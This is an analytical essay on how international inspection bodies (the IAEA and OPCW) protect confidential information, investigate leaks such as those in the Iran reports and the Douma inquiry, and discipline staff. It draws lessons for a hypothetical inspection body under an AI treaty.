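The IAEA's reports to its Board on Iran are marked "For official use only" until the Board lifts the restriction, which it usually does within days. The report dated 3 September 2025 became public on 11 September, and the one dated 4 June 2026 on 10 June. Journalists often get the reports sooner. *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (Cyprus Mail, 27 February 2026) described a confidential report on the day the agency issued it. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed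 while it is under threat* (Associated Press, 2026) did the same with a report that member states received on 13 November.

So many people receive these reports that leaks are hard to prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that each delegation independently has a 1% chance of showing a report to a journalist. If only the Board's 35 members received it, the chance of a leak would be 30%. If all of the IAEA's roughly 180 member states received it, the chance would be 84%, even if every IAEA employee kept it confidential.

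The agency also publishes an annual statement with brief conclusions about groups of states. For some states, it concludes that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For states where it has less access, it concludes only that *declared* material did, because it cannot rule out unreported material.

Iran was in the second group for 2024 and cited the finding in its defence in June 2025. It added that 493 of the agency's 682 inspections in the 32 states without an Additional Protocol in force had taken place in Iran. The restricted report of 31 May described unresolved questions about undeclared material at old sites. Both findings could be correct, because the first covered only declared material, but someone who read only that shorter finding might miss this limit.

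### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Since 2025 Iran has accused the agency of everything from carelessness to spying, and the evidence varies a great deal.

Leaks to the press are the easiest charge against the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to support. In November 2026 Esmaeil Baghaei, the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman, blamed them on American and European pressure and called them an intentional flaw in how the agency is run, according to *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The leaks are real, but they do not prove intent or that agency staff were responsible, since any government that received a report could have passed it on.

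Iran's older complaint, about the amount of detail in the agency's reports, is stronger. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*, from some years earlier, describes how Iran's ambassador, Kazem Gharibabadi, objected to that detail and to how the agency distributed the reports. The agency controls what it writes, although it had less choice after the Board asked for locations and quantities.

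The best documented lapse by inspectors is the removal of papers from Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow. After an inspection on 14 May 2025, two inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency took pages describing the plant's interior to Vienna instead of leaving them at the site. The agency returned the pages on 26 May and told Iran the next day that it regretted the oversight, less than a month before the United States bombed the plant.

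The timing of the attack helps explain why Iran took the matter of the pages seriously, although nothing connects the two. In August Iran called the inspectors' actions a breach of the safeguards agreement and withdrew its acceptance of both inspectors. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) calls that decision unjustified, on the grounds that the pages did not compromise the plant's security and that there was no breach of confidentiality. The claim about confidentiality may be right if a breach means that an unauthorised person learned something. But the inspectors still took away papers that should have stayed on site, and a body that treats such a mistake as harmless will find it harder to make its staff follow the rules.

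**Passing secrets to Israel** is a much graver charge, with weaker evidence. In June 2025 Iranian sources claimed that documents seized from Israel showed it had obtained Iran's confidential letters to the agency (Ynetnews, *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*). According to Shafaq News's *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025), the first published batch included records of contacts between Rafael Grossi and Israel's representative to the agency, among them a request for an "immediate meeting" in May 2016.

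Grossi was Argentina's ambassador in Vienna at the time and became head of the agency only in 2019. A meeting between two ambassadors reveals little about how the agency protects its files. JNS, a news service sympathetic to Israel, wrote in *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* that the papers did not appear to contain concrete evidence. An authentic Iranian letter from an Israeli file would be more serious, but it would not identify who passed it on.

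The charge came up again in November 2026, when Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, accused Grossi of passing information to the country's enemies (*Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries*, Prensa Latina, 2026). The accusation concerned Grossi's loyalty more than any particular document.

In IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi's Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information*, Iran's mission in Vienna argues that Grossi violated the safeguards agreement by publicly discussing where Iran's nuclear material was. The IAEA's published reports also place highly enriched uranium in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. INFCIRC/153 allows the agency to publish only summarised information on nuclear material, and only if the Board decides to do so and the states directly concerned agree. The older INFCIRC/66 allowed the Board to publish summary lists without asking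 the state. Detailed public reports are hard to reconcile with INFCIRC/153 unless the Board's control over its own documents gives it a separate power to publish them.

The agency, for its part, claimed in its report of 31 May 2025 to have "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents, and Grossi called this a bad step (NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*). Iran's reply appears to dismiss the charge as unproven slander. If the agency is right, Iran's worries about the agency's security have some basis, since another intelligence service could have obtained the same documents.

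People can also make money from this kind of information. The Associated Press reports that Iran wrote to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The maximum reward is about 154 times the annual salary of an inspector earning $130,000.

### Whether more openness would help

People who want inspection bodies to publish more argue that nobody has reason to trust an unexplained finding. The Salisbury case and the later dispute over the OPCW's report on an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, support them. Defenders of secrecy reply that witnesses may face reprisals, that governments will pressure laboratories and experts whose names they know, and that states will cooperate less if they expect the press to report their cooperation. The planned trip to Spiez shows that the risk to laboratories is real.

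These arguments mostly concern different kinds of information. Critics usually want to know how inspectors reached a conclusion, which an inspection body can often explain without naming a witness or a laboratory. Iran objects mainly to the disclosure of locations, sources and its own correspondence, which can do lasting harm. An inspection body could therefore publish much more about its methods while guarding names and places more strictly than the IAEA does now.

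An inspection body can also describe a confidential document in general terms. In September 2025 the IAEA and Iran agreed on procedures for resuming inspections (IAEA, 2025). Director General Grossi told the Board that the text was not public, but outlined what it meant. Other governments learned that an agreement existed, but they had to trust his description of it. Iran declared the agreement terminated ten weeks later, so the case is weak evidence that keeping a text confidential secures lasting cooperation.

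Early leaks weaken the case for delaying publication. If journalists are likely to obtain a report within hours, the body could publish its own summary when governments receive the full text. The inspected party would lose a few days to respond privately, but the public would no longer depend on the passages diplomats chose to show reporters.

### What an AI inspection body could publish

An AI treaty could require a short public summary after every inspection, in a format that all member states had approved in advance. No state would then have to consent each time, and a missing summary would not suggest guilt. The table lists what the summary might contain.

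| Item | What readers could judge from it | What it could reveal | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which rule and how many sites the finding covers | A secret location, or the start of a training run | Number of sites and the quarter of the year |
| Method | Whether the checks could have caught a violation | Gaps that a cheat could use | General method, without the random selections |
| Access refused | Whether the inspectors missed something important | Where the most sensitive work takes place | Type of access refused and its effect on the finding |
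| Finding and confidence | Whether the developer complied, and how sure the inspectors are | How much cheating could go unnoticed; how close a model is to a danger threshold | A fixed scale, with the margin of error |
| Dissenting views | Whether the inspectors agreed | Who disagreed, or a secret within the argument | An unsigned explanation with the secrets removed |

Disclosing the scope of an inspection can reveal confidential information. If a large training run automatically triggers an inspection, competitors can infer from the announcement that a new model is coming. Published totals can also reveal individual figures. If a country has two developers and the body publishes the national number of AI chips, each developer can subtract its own chips to learn how many the other has. Many national statistics offices avoid this problem by withholding a total if fewer than three companies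 contribute to it.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 IAEA tools with possible equivalents for AI, and recommends that inventories of data centre hardware go privately to the verification authority. Developers could voluntarily publish other information, such as incident reports and their participation in outside audits, but they would have little reason to volunteer bad news. Krawec considers a public database of news, research papers, patents and chip shipments more feasible in the short term, because it would not need anyone's permission. Outsiders could use it to look for activity that an inspection summary left out.

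**Refused access** should appear in the summary because developers are less tempted to refuse inspectors when doing so would embarrass them. The IAEA's June 2026 report on Iran is a useful model, as it lists the facilities that inspectors could not enter and states that the agency cannot give the current size or location of the uranium stockpile. For a data centre, the summary might state that inspectors could not examine records from one hall and therefore reached no finding about it, without describing what the hall was for. Legitimate refusals should be worded differently from obstructive ones. Otherwise, developers would face the same embarrassment for protecting an irrelevant secret as for hiding a violation.

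The body should state its **confidence** as a number where possible. A random sample of 300 records could contain no violations even if just under 1% of the archive's records are violations. In an archive of ten million records, that rate would mean nearly 100,000 violations, so reporting only "no violations found" would mislead most readers. The inspected developer already knows how many records it had to open, but publishing the sample size would help other developers estimate their chances of getting caught. The body could vary the sample size between inspections and publish only the minimum.

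The IAEA report deals well with findings that do not come from a random sample. It separates what inspectors verified from what they estimated. They had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. An AI body could likewise distinguish tests its inspectors ran from results the developer supplied. It would have to be careful with tests of dangerous capabilities, because someone planning an attack could use a precise score to choose which model to steal.

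Dissenting views are difficult to publish when the inspection team is small. If only one inspector is an expert on chips, readers can probably tell who wrote an unsigned objection about chips, and that inspector's government or a future employer could apply pressure. But leaving out a serious disagreement invites suspicion that managers suppressed it, and may encourage the inspector to go to the press. The public summary could state the disputed point and how it would change the finding, and member states could receive the full argument. The inspector should see the wording first, and someone outside the inspection team should decide whether a proposed cut protects a secret or only spares the body embarrassment.

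## Investigating a suspected breach

When confidential information leaks, an inspection body has to find out what happened without spreading the secret further or punishing the wrong person. The OPCW's confidentiality policy sets out a procedure for this. The best-known investigation under that procedure concerned leaks about an alleged chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. Years later, a tribunal overturned the sanction against one of the two inspectors involved.

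### The OPCW procedure

The OPCW policy covers two kinds of misconduct. A breach of confidentiality is any unauthorised disclosure of the organisation's information, whatever the motive and whether or not it did harm. A handling violation is a failure to follow the rules for storing, sharing or releasing confidential information, where that failure creates a clear risk of disclosure. An inspector who sends a plant diagram from a private email account may have committed a handling violation even if only an authorised colleague opens it. If the email goes to the wrong address, the disclosure is also a breach.

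The Director-General must open an investigation if a member state alleges a breach, or if there is "sufficient indication" that someone has violated a duty to protect confidential information. Sufficient indication means a reasonable belief based on facts that can be put into words, not just a hunch. Finding an internal document on a public website would be enough. A state should make its allegation in writing and, if possible, describe the information, the time and place of the breach and the damage it expects. A company cannot force an investigation, but it could give the Director-General the facts that justify one.

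The Director-General directs the investigation personally but may hand the detailed work to a senior staff member. It starts with a preliminary review of whether there is a prima facie case, meaning an allegation with enough evidence that, if true, could lead a reasonable decision-maker to find a violation. If there is not, the Director-General can close the matter. If there is and the breach affects a member state, the Director-General tells the Executive Council that an investigation is under way, but may give it details only if that state consents.

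Any states and staff members involved must receive written notice as soon as the Director-General decides to investigate. This lets an innocent employee start looking for old emails and witnesses, but it also gives a guilty one a chance to delete evidence. An AI inspection body could copy the relevant mailboxes and access logs just before it sends the notice.

If a prima facie case points to a serving employee, the organisation can restrict that person's duties and access to information during the investigation. It can also stop the person's pay or, in serious cases, suspend them. The organisation should explain its reasons and how to challenge the decision in a registered letter. Cutting off access is easy to justify because it protects secrets and does fairly little harm to someone who later proves innocent. Stopping pay does not protect secrets, and makes it harder for the accused to hire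 a lawyer.

Investigators can search the organisation's records, interview staff in confidence, and consult the states and companies concerned. Staff must supply relevant facts, but nobody may use coercion to get information. Member states have to cooperate only "to the extent possible", which gives a government that wants to hide something considerable room to withhold help. The proceedings are confidential because a detailed account of a leak can easily repeat the leaked information.

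The Director-General then prepares two versions of the report. The full one goes to those directly involved, including any accused staff member, and to the state that made the allegation. Any member state can ask for the redacted one, which omits confidential material and private facts about staff that have no bearing on the case. If the report finds a breach, it should assess the severity by four factors:

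1. whether the breach was deliberate, accidental or negligent;
2. whether it violated the policy or a specific agreement, such as a secrecy agreement;
3. how much damage it did, or could do, to anyone concerned;
4. how much private advantage anyone gained from it.

The policy does not rank these factors, and they can conflict. For example, an inspector who accidentally exposes a model's weights may do far more damage than one who deliberately tells a friend when the next model is due.

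If an investigation is unfinished three months after the decision to investigate, a progress report must describe the steps taken so far and the reasons for the delay. It goes to everyone who will receive the full report except the people under investigation. If the obstacles are too great, the Director-General can close the investigation and ask the Confidentiality Commission to consider the case.

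If the investigation establishes that there was no breach or violation, the report should include a statement exonerating the accused. The policy provides no equivalent statement for someone whose guilt the investigators could neither prove nor rule out, although that is a likely result when many people had access to a document.

### The Confidentiality Commission

The commission has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regional groups. Member states nominate them and the Conference appoints them, but they serve as individuals. They may not hold any other office in the organisation or have financial ties to it. Their backgrounds may include dispute resolution, law, data security, military security and the chemical industry.

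The commission can consider a dispute between a member state and the organisation over a breach, a dispute between two states that choose it as their forum, and other confidentiality disputes that the Conference refers to it. If consultations fail, a state that is unhappy with the Director-General's report can ask for the commission to meet. Neither an accused inspector nor a company that has lost a secret can bring a case.

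The commission tries mediation first, normally through a committee of five with one person from each region. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can make a binding decision only when the dispute is between two states and both have agreed to arbitration. So if a company loses a secret through an inspector, its government cannot get a binding ruling against the OPCW from the commission.

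The commission does not appear to have decided a dispute, and no such case is publicly known. It still meets every year, and OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) reproduces the Deputy Director-General's opening speech from that October. The lack of cases may be good news if governments have settled their complaints privately. But a state also has little reason to argue its case before 20 people and show them more of its secrets for a recommendation the other side can ignore.

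### The IAEA's approach

The IAEA has published much less about how it would investigate a leak. The Model Additional Protocol requires a procedure for breaches but leaves the steps to the agency's own secrecy regime. An internal oversight office investigates staff misconduct and would presumably investigate breaches of confidentiality too. Modulaw's *Case Law Digest 2025* (2025), a law firm's summary of employment rulings, describes how the office handled a former employee's harassment complaint. The office worked with an external investigator, found no evidence of misconduct and closed the case. The Director General then refused to release the office's report.

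An aggrieved state with an INFCIRC/153 safeguards agreement can take most unresolved disputes about the agreement to arbitrators whose decisions bind both sides, which gives it one advantage over a member of the OPCW. These disputes should include those about the IAEA's duty to protect secrets.

The OPCW's category of handling violations would have helped in the dispute over the pages that two IAEA inspectors took from Fordow. The IAEA denied any breach of confidentiality, but under the OPCW policy the inspectors could have been at fault even if nobody unauthorised had seen the pages. A written allegation from Iran would have obliged the Director-General to investigate. Under the policy, the investigation report should also have proposed ways to prevent a repetition, which might have done more for Iran's confidence than an expression of regret.

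### The Douma inquiry

More than 40 people died in Douma, then under rebel control, on 7 April 2018. The United States, Britain and France blamed a chemical attack by the Syrian government and bombed Syria a week later. The OPCW sent its Fact-Finding Mission, which could determine whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. The mission published an interim report in July. In its final report, on 1 March 2019, it found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon.

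In May 2019, an internal engineering assessment of two gas cylinders from Douma appeared on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, which disputed claims of chemical attacks by the Syrian government. According to the assessment, the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air, which would suggest that rebels had staged the scene. Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, wrote the assessment. In *OPCW whistleblower calls out next phase of Syria's chemical weapons deception*, he calls himself Inspector A, the name the organisation later gave him.

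The OPCW suspended Henderson two days after the leak and had him escorted from its headquarters, according to al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), an account highly critical of both inspectors. The formal investigation did not begin until July. The confidentiality policy permits suspension only after someone has established a prima facie case, so either the preliminary review was very quick or the organisation relied on its general staff rules.

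Fernando Arias, then Director-General of the OPCW, put the Deputy Director-General in charge of the investigation and brought in outside investigators. They interviewed 29 people and searched email records and other electronic evidence. The OPCW published its findings in February 2020, about seven months after the investigation began.

The case against Henderson was that in August 2018 he recruited university professors to help him, although the head of the Fact-Finding Mission had told him not to contact outsiders about the cylinders. He told the professors that the OPCW had officially engaged them, and gave them a USB drive that he said contained only public material. A forensic examination of the drive found documents and images that the organisation had classified as Highly Protected. Henderson also sent the professors drafts from a personal Gmail account, and showed the assessment to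 at least seven colleagues who did not need to see it.

Henderson did obtain written permission to work with a university, more than a month after he had approached the professors. The investigators found that he got it by misleading a senior official who did not know about the earlier instruction. Even without that finding, the permission would not have covered the Highly Protected files, because he had told the official that he would supply only open-source material. The finding of a breach therefore looks sound, although Henderson gave the investigators no evidence.

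Inspector B was Brendan Whelan, the main author of the mission's first draft report, who left the OPCW at the end of August 2018. The investigators found that he kept approaching employees to discuss Highly Protected information about Douma, and that some of them had no need to know it. The published report does not specify what he told them, possibly because it is redacted. Outsiders therefore cannot check this finding, although they can at least roughly check the one about the USB drive.

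The investigators also noted that Whelan knew about Henderson's assessment before it became public, although Henderson had completed it more than five months after Whelan left. A month before the leak, Whelan had referred an employee to an article on the same website. But the investigators did not find enough evidence to conclude that either man had sent the assessment to the site.

They had many other possible sources of the leak to consider. At least seven colleagues had seen the assessment, and the professors had received drafts. al-bab reports that on 26 April, more than two weeks before publication, Russia sent the OPCW a letter about the cylinders making points remarkably similar to Henderson's. Russia's own experts could have reached the same view, but the letter raises the possibility that a government had the document before the website did.

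Both inspectors refused to give evidence, which the OPCW called a breach of their duty to cooperate. That duty may not have applied to them, because the policy imposes it on "staff members" and neither man still worked for the organisation when the formal investigation began. The investigators did not treat the inspectors' silence as proof of the leak. An AI inspection body could avoid this dispute by having its secrecy agreement require staff to cooperate with investigations even after they leave, except where their answers might incriminate them.

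The report is weakest in its judgment of severity. It called both men's breaches serious and "deliberate and premeditated", but explained this only in terms of Henderson's assessment, which others had used to attack the organisation's credibility. Most of that damage came from publication, which the investigators could not attribute to either inspector. They mentioned no private gain by either man. Judging each man's breaches separately would have made it clearer what harm Whelan's conversations had done.

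The inquiry also left out an apparently more obvious disclosure. In October 2019, according to al-bab, Whelan presented emails, text messages and draft reports to an invited panel in Brussels under the name Alex. WikiLeaks published ten documents about Douma over the following weeks. The OPCW's report mentions neither event, probably because the investigation concerned breaches related to Henderson's assessment. Covering them would have required a wider scope and fresh notice to Whelan.

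### The claim that the OPCW suppressed evidence

Henderson and Whelan argue that the organisation's real misconduct was to leave out evidence that did not fit its conclusion. Whelan (2026) describes writing to Arias in March 2019 about two omissions from the final report. One was the opinion of German military toxicologists, who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of the deaths. The other was evidence that certain chlorinated chemicals at the scene were present only at levels expected in the natural environment.

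*‘Highly Protected’* (Maté, 2026) sets out the toxicologists' reasoning. The victims seemed to have collapsed almost at once, in piles in the middle of two rooms, with rapid foaming at the mouth and nose. The experts would not have expected this from chlorine, which people normally try to escape. Maté also alleges that senior officials tried to replace the original interim report with a doctored version, until Whelan found out and protested. The Nation has raised the possibility that the United States pressed officials to cover up doubts about the attack.

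Whelan's account of the aftermath matters most for judging the inquiry. He received no reply to his first letter, and officials told him he could write again if he wanted to meet Arias. In June 2019, Arias replied by reminding Whelan of his secrecy agreement. In August, Whelan emailed two former colleagues who had gone with him to meet the toxicologists. They forwarded the message to the Director-General's chief of cabinet, who replied that Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person". Whelan says he learned the same day that he was a suspect in the leak of Henderson's assessment.

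The OPCW answered that disagreement within an investigation is normal. According to al-bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019), Arias said the organisation encourages "serious and professional" internal debate. The 2020 report added that Whelan had agreed in writing to the interim report after raising some concerns. The mission did most of the analysis after he left, when it examined many witness interviews, received laboratory results and consulted three independent experts on the cylinders. Officials said Henderson's assessment concerned responsibility for the attack, which the Fact-Finding Mission could not consider, and told him to take it to a new team whose job was to identify attackers.

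In 2023 that new team blamed at least one Syrian air force helicopter. It cited a toxicologist who considered the symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté objects that the toxicologist assessed only selected witness accounts and did not address the foaming visible in videos.

Whelan's complaint about the omission is well supported. In its submission to the tribunal, as quoted by Maté, the OPCW acknowledged that Whelan's letters contained Highly Protected information from toxicologists that did not appear in the final report. The omission does not establish bad faith or prove that the Germans were right. Later evidence may have outweighed their opinion, but readers could not judge this because the report never mentioned it. Whelan's own draft had reached no firm conclusion. According to al-bab, it treated a non-chemical incident as one possible explanation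 for the deaths and did not rule out a chemical attack.

The OPCW's definition of a breach disregards intention, so the inspectors could be right about the science and still have broken the rules by disclosing information without authorisation. One of the charges against Whelan is harder to justify. Maté reports that the OPCW accused him of improperly including Highly Protected information in his letters to Director-General Arias. Whelan may have sent the letters by an insecure route, but the Director-General is responsible for all the organisation's confidential information and plainly had a need to know.

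### The tribunal's ruling for Whelan

The OPCW formally censured Whelan in 2020 and barred him from working there again. He challenged the decision before the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which ruled for him in late 2025. Few people noticed the ruling until he wrote about the case the following April.

Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*, a summary sympathetic to Whelan, reports that the tribunal set aside the OPCW's decisions of 2020 and 2022 and awarded him €20,000 in moral damages and €2,000 in costs. He had first sought €350,000 in damages, according to al-bab. Almassian writes that the OPCW had not properly informed Whelan of the charges and had denied him due process before imposing the sanctions.

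The OPCW had told Whelan that he was a suspect and invited him to comment on the draft report, but he set conditions that the organisation would not accept. A draft report is not a list of charges, however. By Whelan's account, the notice he received concerned the leak of the assessment to the website, while the published finding against him concerned conversations with OPCW employees. Someone who prepares to answer the first accusation may not be ready to answer the second.

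The policy may have contributed to the problem. It requires notice that an investigation has begun and gives an accused staff member access to the full report, but its breach procedure does not include a letter setting out the final charges and the proposed penalty, with time to respond. For former employees, it also lets the Director-General skip the Joint Disciplinary Committee, the internal panel that advises on discipline. An AI inspection body could send a charge letter that identifies each disclosure, its approximate date, the recipient and the rule it broke. If the investigators later changed the accusation, they would have to send a new letter and allow another 30 days for a reply.

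According to al-bab, the tribunal decided the case on disciplinary procedure, so the ruling did not establish that Whelan had kept the OPCW's secrets. Nor did the tribunal decide what killed the people in Douma or whether the OPCW had suppressed evidence. It set aside Whelan's sanctions, not Henderson's. Whelan says the outcome vindicates those who challenged the Douma report, but his best support for that claim comes from documents the OPCW submitted in its defence, not from a finding by the judges.

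According to al-bab, the tribunal also appears to have called for the withdrawal of the 2020 investigation report, which was still on the OPCW's website months after the ruling. If so, a flaw in the treatment of one inspector has cast doubt on the published findings about both inspectors, including the much stronger evidence from the USB drive. Separate reports would have limited the damage.

### Who should direct the inquiry

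Arias received Whelan's complaint about the Douma report, ordered the leak investigation and then decided the penalty. He delegated the investigation to his deputy and hired outsiders to carry it out, which was better than running it himself. But the deputy worked for him, and the outsiders investigated only the leak. Even a fair inquiry would have been unlikely to convince anyone who believed that the organisation was protecting itself.

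Whelan also objected that the chief of cabinet, who controlled access to Arias, had represented France at the OPCW when France took part in the air strikes on Syria. Someone without that history could have handled the complaint, though the history does not prove that the official acted improperly. The policy requires members of the Confidentiality Commission to step aside if they have a conflict of interest, but its breach procedure has no similar rule for the Director-General or the officials who assist in an investigation.

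There are good reasons to involve the head of the organisation. The chemical weapons treaty makes the Director-General primarily responsible for protecting confidential information, a leak may require action within hours, and every outside investigator adds another person who knows the secret. An AI inspection body could let its head freeze accounts and cut off access, but give the rest of the investigation to an outsider whenever the leaked material criticises the head or a report the head has approved. It could vet three or four such people in advance, perhaps retired judges with technical advisers, so that one could be appointed quickly in an emergency.

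A panel of members chosen by governments would be riskier. Russia, Syria's main ally, was trying to discredit the Douma investigation, while three other member states had bombed Syria over the attack. A panel with nominees from these countries might have spent more time on that dispute than on finding out who had copied which file. The outside investigators could be drawn by lot from a list that all member states had approved, with citizens of the countries involved excluded.

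Someone other than the investigator should decide the penalty, and an appeal should reopen the facts. In judgment No. 5026, which Modulaw summarises, the ILO tribunal annulled the World Health Organization's dismissal of an employee for sexual harassment. The internal appeal board had deferred to the investigators instead of weighing the evidence again. The investigators had failed to identify key witnesses or check hotel records, and had finished nearly four years after the alleged incident. The equivalent records in a leak inquiry would be access logs, which an organisation may delete after a few months unless ordered to keep them.

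### What the accused may see

People cannot defend themselves against evidence they have not seen, but showing them the evidence in a leak case may disclose more secrets. The OPCW policy gives an accused staff member the full investigation report. An accused inspector will often have seen the leaked material already, so sharing it with them adds little risk. But the inspector's lawyer usually hasn't seen it, and the report may also include other people's secrets or reveal how the organisation traced the leak.

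International bodies cannot rely on confidentiality alone to withhold an investigation report. In the IAEA harassment case, the agency offered the former employee an oral explanation instead of the report. The tribunal held in judgment No. 4954 that this was not enough, because the Director General had relied on the report to reject the complaint. It awarded him €10,000 in damages and €10,000 in costs. He was the complainant, not the accused, and the report did not concern safeguards secrets, but a staff member facing dismissal has at least as strong a claim to see the evidence.

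The tribunal does allow some evidence to be withheld from the accused. Fishman (2021), in *Tip of the Month*, discusses a former employee whom UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, dismissed for sexually harassing or making unwelcome advances to 21 women. UNESCO did not give him the full witness statements or the women's identities, which would normally be a breach of due process. All seven judges heard the case and sought "a reasonable balance" between the accused's rights and the confidentiality of harassment investigations. They did not create a general right to conceal evidence, and a body investigating a leak should not assume that trade secrets would receive the same treatment as the names of harassment victims.

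An AI body could let the accused and a vetted lawyer read the case file in a secure room, without taking copies. If the case file contained an algorithmic insight the accused had never seen, the investigators could replace it with a description such as "a method that cuts training costs". The replacement would be fair if the question was who opened a document, but not if the accused argued that the method was already public. In that case, an independent expert could compare the method with published work and report the result to both sides.

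The accused also needs records of their own access. Whelan disputes the OPCW's account of when his role in the Douma investigation ended. The organisation told the tribunal that he had completed his handover on 12 July 2018, but Arias wrote in a 2019 letter that Whelan had stayed on the team until he completed the handover, by 3 August. The date affects what he had a right to see in the intervening weeks. A signed record of when each person's access begins and ends would settle such a dispute quickly.

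### How much proof is enough

The OPCW policy defines the evidence needed to open an investigation and to establish a prima facie case, but its breach procedure does not specify how sure investigators must be before they find someone responsible. The ILO tribunal requires a high degree of certainty.

Judgment No. 4047 concerned Elizabeth Hardon, a staff union leader whom the European Patent Office dismissed in January 2016, with a 20% cut to her pension. The charges included unauthorised disclosure of confidential material and threatening or harassing staff. The tribunal set the dismissal aside. Under the ruling, as quoted by the Kluwer Patent Blog, an organisation must prove misconduct "beyond a reasonable doubt" before imposing a disciplinary sanction. That standard was settled case law, so it also applies to the OPCW and the IAEA.

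The United Nations has its own tribunals, which use a lower standard of proof for serious misconduct. A United Nations summary of a 2025 case describes "clear and convincing evidence" that Ernest Hunt, in coordination with colleagues, had secretly communicated with a reporter about an investment by the UN pension fund. In a fraud case from the same year, the appeals tribunal explained that such evidence must make the misconduct highly probable.

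| Standard | Where it applies | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable belief based on stated facts | OPCW policy | Opening an investigation |
| Evidence that could support a finding if true | OPCW policy | Interim restrictions on staff |
| Clear and convincing evidence | UN tribunals | Dismissal for serious misconduct |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | ILO tribunal | Any disciplinary sanction |

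Leaks are hard to prove to either of the higher standards when many people had the document. Suppose that ten people had a copy and each was equally likely to have leaked it. The odds that any particular person did so are then 1 to 9. New evidence changes the odds as follows:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if that person were the leaker than if they were not. If one of the ten had recommended the website a month earlier, the ratio might be 4. The odds would rise to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. Reaching 90% would take evidence with a ratio of 81, and 99% would take 891. (Tribunals do not attach percentages to their standards, so these figures are only illustrations.)

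An inspection body can get better evidence by giving each reader a copy with slightly different wording, so that a leaked copy points to one person, unless somebody else stole it. This would not work for an algorithmic insight that an inspector passes on from memory. If several companies are working on the same problem, a rival might be only two or three times as likely to adopt the method soon after an inspection with a leak as without one.

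The AI body could require less proof for measures that protect information than for punishment. It might move an inspector to other files on reasonable suspicion, with full pay and a review after 30 days, but require proof beyond reasonable doubt for dismissal. Many inspectors would still see a transfer as a punishment, so the body should not record it as one or count it against them in performance reviews.

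A low threshold would also give inspected parties a way to remove an inspector who was close to finding a violation. The OPCW must investigate whenever a member state alleges a breach, so a government could make an allegation in the middle of an inspection. The requirement for a prima facie case before any interim measures offers some protection. An AI body could also require that a replacement take over all the notes and continue the inspection, so that a false accusation would gain the developer a few days at most.

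## Punishing a breach and compensating those harmed

After an investigation establishes a breach, the inspection body can discipline the person responsible and, in a serious case, allow a national court to try them. Neither step compensates a company whose secret was disclosed. The chemical weapons treaty exempts the OPCW from liability for such losses, and member states differ widely on whether to pay compensation themselves.

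### Penalties for serving and former staff

The OPCW annex obliges the Director-General to punish staff who have violated their duty of confidentiality. The policy adds that the penalty should reflect the severity of the breach and the person's share of the responsibility, but leaves the range of penalties to the staff rules. These broadly follow the model of the United Nations, whose own rules list nine measures:

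1. written censure;
2. loss of one or more salary steps;
3. a delay before the next pay rise;
4. suspension without pay;
5. a fine;
6. a delay before the person can seek promotion;
7. demotion;
8. separation from service, with notice or pay in place of notice, and with or without an indemnity;
9. dismissal.

Most disciplinary measures have no effect on someone who has already left. Under the OPCW policy, former staff can be censured in writing, barred from working for the organisation again, or stripped of financial or other entitlements, such as those in its Provident Fund, a retirement savings scheme. The first two matter little to a person with no plans to return. Brendan Whelan, the former Douma inspector, received both before a tribunal set them aside.

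Losing entitlements could hurt more, but only while the organisation still holds the money. If it had paid 15% of a $130,000 salary into the fund for seven years, an inspector would have $136,500 at stake on the last day of work, and possibly nothing a month later if the fund pays out on departure. The policy also does not specify whether the Director-General could take the employee's own contributions, and a tribunal would probably be reluctant to allow this. If an AI inspection body deferred some pay, it would have money to withhold for longer after an inspector left.

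### Whether the penalty fits

Staff can appeal both a penalty and the finding behind it. The United Nations Appeals Tribunal's *Ernest Edward Hunt v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025) concerned a senior investment officer at the UN pension fund. The UN ended his employment in May 2023 on several charges. Hunt had harassed a junior colleague and abused his authority, mainly by disparaging her qualifications and integrity to other staff. He had given a financial journalist details of a proposed infrastructure investment, along with an internal memo objecting to it that he had written. He had also helped to run a for-profit tourist railway since 2006 without permission, and had not declared about 100 shares in it.

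In disciplinary cases, the UN's judges check whether the organisation established the facts, whether those facts amount to misconduct, whether the penalty is proportionate and whether the procedure was fair. They intervene in the choice of penalty only if it was, for example, unlawful, arbitrary, excessive or "absurd in its severity", not merely because they would have chosen a different one.

Hunt's penalty passed this test. His seniority counted against him, as did the power gap between him and his colleague, the deliberate and repeated nature of his conduct, the number of violations, and the risk the leak posed to the UN's reputation. He argued that he had been trying to protect the pension fund's assets. The tribunal answered that this motive, even if it counted in his favour, would not outweigh these factors. It also noted that he had received an indemnity, so the UN had not used its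 harshest measure.

The judgment is a poor guide to the penalty for a leak alone. The judges relied on the combination of charges, and the lower tribunal had put particular weight on the UN's zero-tolerance policy for harassment. Neither judgment depended on how much money the disclosure had cost anyone. An inspector with a clean record who leaked one trade secret could argue that Hunt had done far more and still left with an indemnity. The organisation would reply that an inspector's whole job, unlike Hunt's, depends on secrecy.

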